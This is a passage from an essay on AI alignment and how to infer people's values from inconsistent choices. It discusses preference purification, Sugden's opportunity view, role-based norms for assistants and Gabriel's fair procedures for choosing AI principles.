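Other writers agree that people can be inconsistent without making a mistake. An essay published by LSE suggests that desires for health or tasty food are vague, so there may be several permissible ways to trade them off, and our surroundings may lead us to use different ones on different days. *Do I contradict myself?* describes someone whose favourite film depends on their mood and who wants their moods to keep changing. This person does not want the consistent preferences that a system might wait for them to develop.

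Defenders of purification have answered the charge about the inner agent. *The econ within or the econ above* bases purification on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than procedural rationality, which concerns how they reason. Purification then doesn't require an agent inside the person who reasons perfectly. Fumagalli (2025) also defends theories based on informed preferences against the objection in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. These answers may remove the implausible psychology, but attitudes can often fit together in more than one way. A student could become consistent by valuing the mug at $3.12 in both situations or at $7.12 in both.

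A narrower proposal, in Justice Everywhere's *Which Option is Best for Me?*, is to judge whether whole patterns of choice express a value the person is committed to. It is meant mainly for problems of self-control that people acknowledge themselves. If the woman is committed to devotion, her two early meals would count as lapses, but the proposal would not settle whether she fasts from devotion or social pressure.

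Sugden's alternative is to give people opportunities and let them choose, without trying to measure their welfare. He regards a person as responsible for their past, present and future choices, including ones they would now rather not make. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev object that on this view no choice can count as a mistake, even when addicts say they have lost control or a supermarket uses scent to change what its customers want. Sugden's approach also gives little guidance to a doctor or a machine that has to decide for someone who cannot choose.

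### Norms for roles and fair procedures

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors propose that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social roles instead of trying to satisfy people's preferences. They think developers already do something like this. When people rate a language model's answers, they usually judge whether the answers are helpful, harmless or truthful rather than say what they want for themselves.

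They suggest modelling a general-purpose assistant on a good human assistant, who does not assume certainty about what someone values or pretend to know which of two very different options is better. Such an assistant could help the woman plan her evening meals and answer questions about fasting safely, but would let her decide whether to fast. Underdetermination would be much less damaging because the assistant would not need a complete reward function for her.

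Some of the problem remains, because an assistant still has to work out what its user is trying to do. Zhi-Xuan and co-authors accept that the assistant must learn each user's preferences, separately from learning how to help. They also suggest that it might dissuade an angry user from acting against "their better nature". This requires the normative assumption that the user's calm wishes are more their own than their angry ones.

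One proposal is for the people affected by each kind of system to negotiate its norms. Where they have not reached an agreement, the system could follow norms they would agree to if they negotiated. This is easier than real negotiation, but someone has to predict the agreement using a model of what the parties value and how they reason. The proposal's supporters also expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a way to rank every outcome. That seems right for rules such as not manipulating users, although people who agree on that rule may still disagree about whether advice to stop fasting is manipulative.

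Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, asks how to choose principles for AI fairly when people disagree. He does not want to build people's existing preferences into AI, partly because people living with poverty or discrimination may lower their hopes to avoid disappointment. He also thinks finding the true moral theory would not be enough, since many people would still reject it. He wants principles that people with a wide range of reasonable views can accept, and considers three ways to find them.

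One way to avoid imposing the designer's values is to look for moral beliefs that people around the world already share. Gabriel thinks human rights are promising because they have support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. Shared beliefs like these would rule out interpretations of behaviour in which people want to be harmed, but they would probably not settle whether loss aversion is a bias.

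The second is John Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, where people choose principles without knowing who they will be or what moral views they will hold. Someone who did not know whether they would be fasting out of devotion or under pressure might want an assistant that left the fast alone but made it easy to ask for help with stopping. Their choice depends on how they weigh unwanted interference against going without help, so the veil does not remove every judgement about what is good for people.

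The third approach is to combine people's views. Gabriel prefers voting and broad public discussion to a mathematical formula for merging their preferences. Choosing an assumption this way could give it wide legitimacy, but a majority that never fasts could still outvote those who do.

A fair procedure for choosing the assumption answers the complaint that designers had no right to choose it for everyone else, but it does not show that the assumption is true of a particular person. If normative assumptions are evidence about values that people have independently of them, a fair vote can still get the woman's values wrong. If they define people's values, the vote would decide what she values, and she could reasonably object that her neighbours should not have that power.
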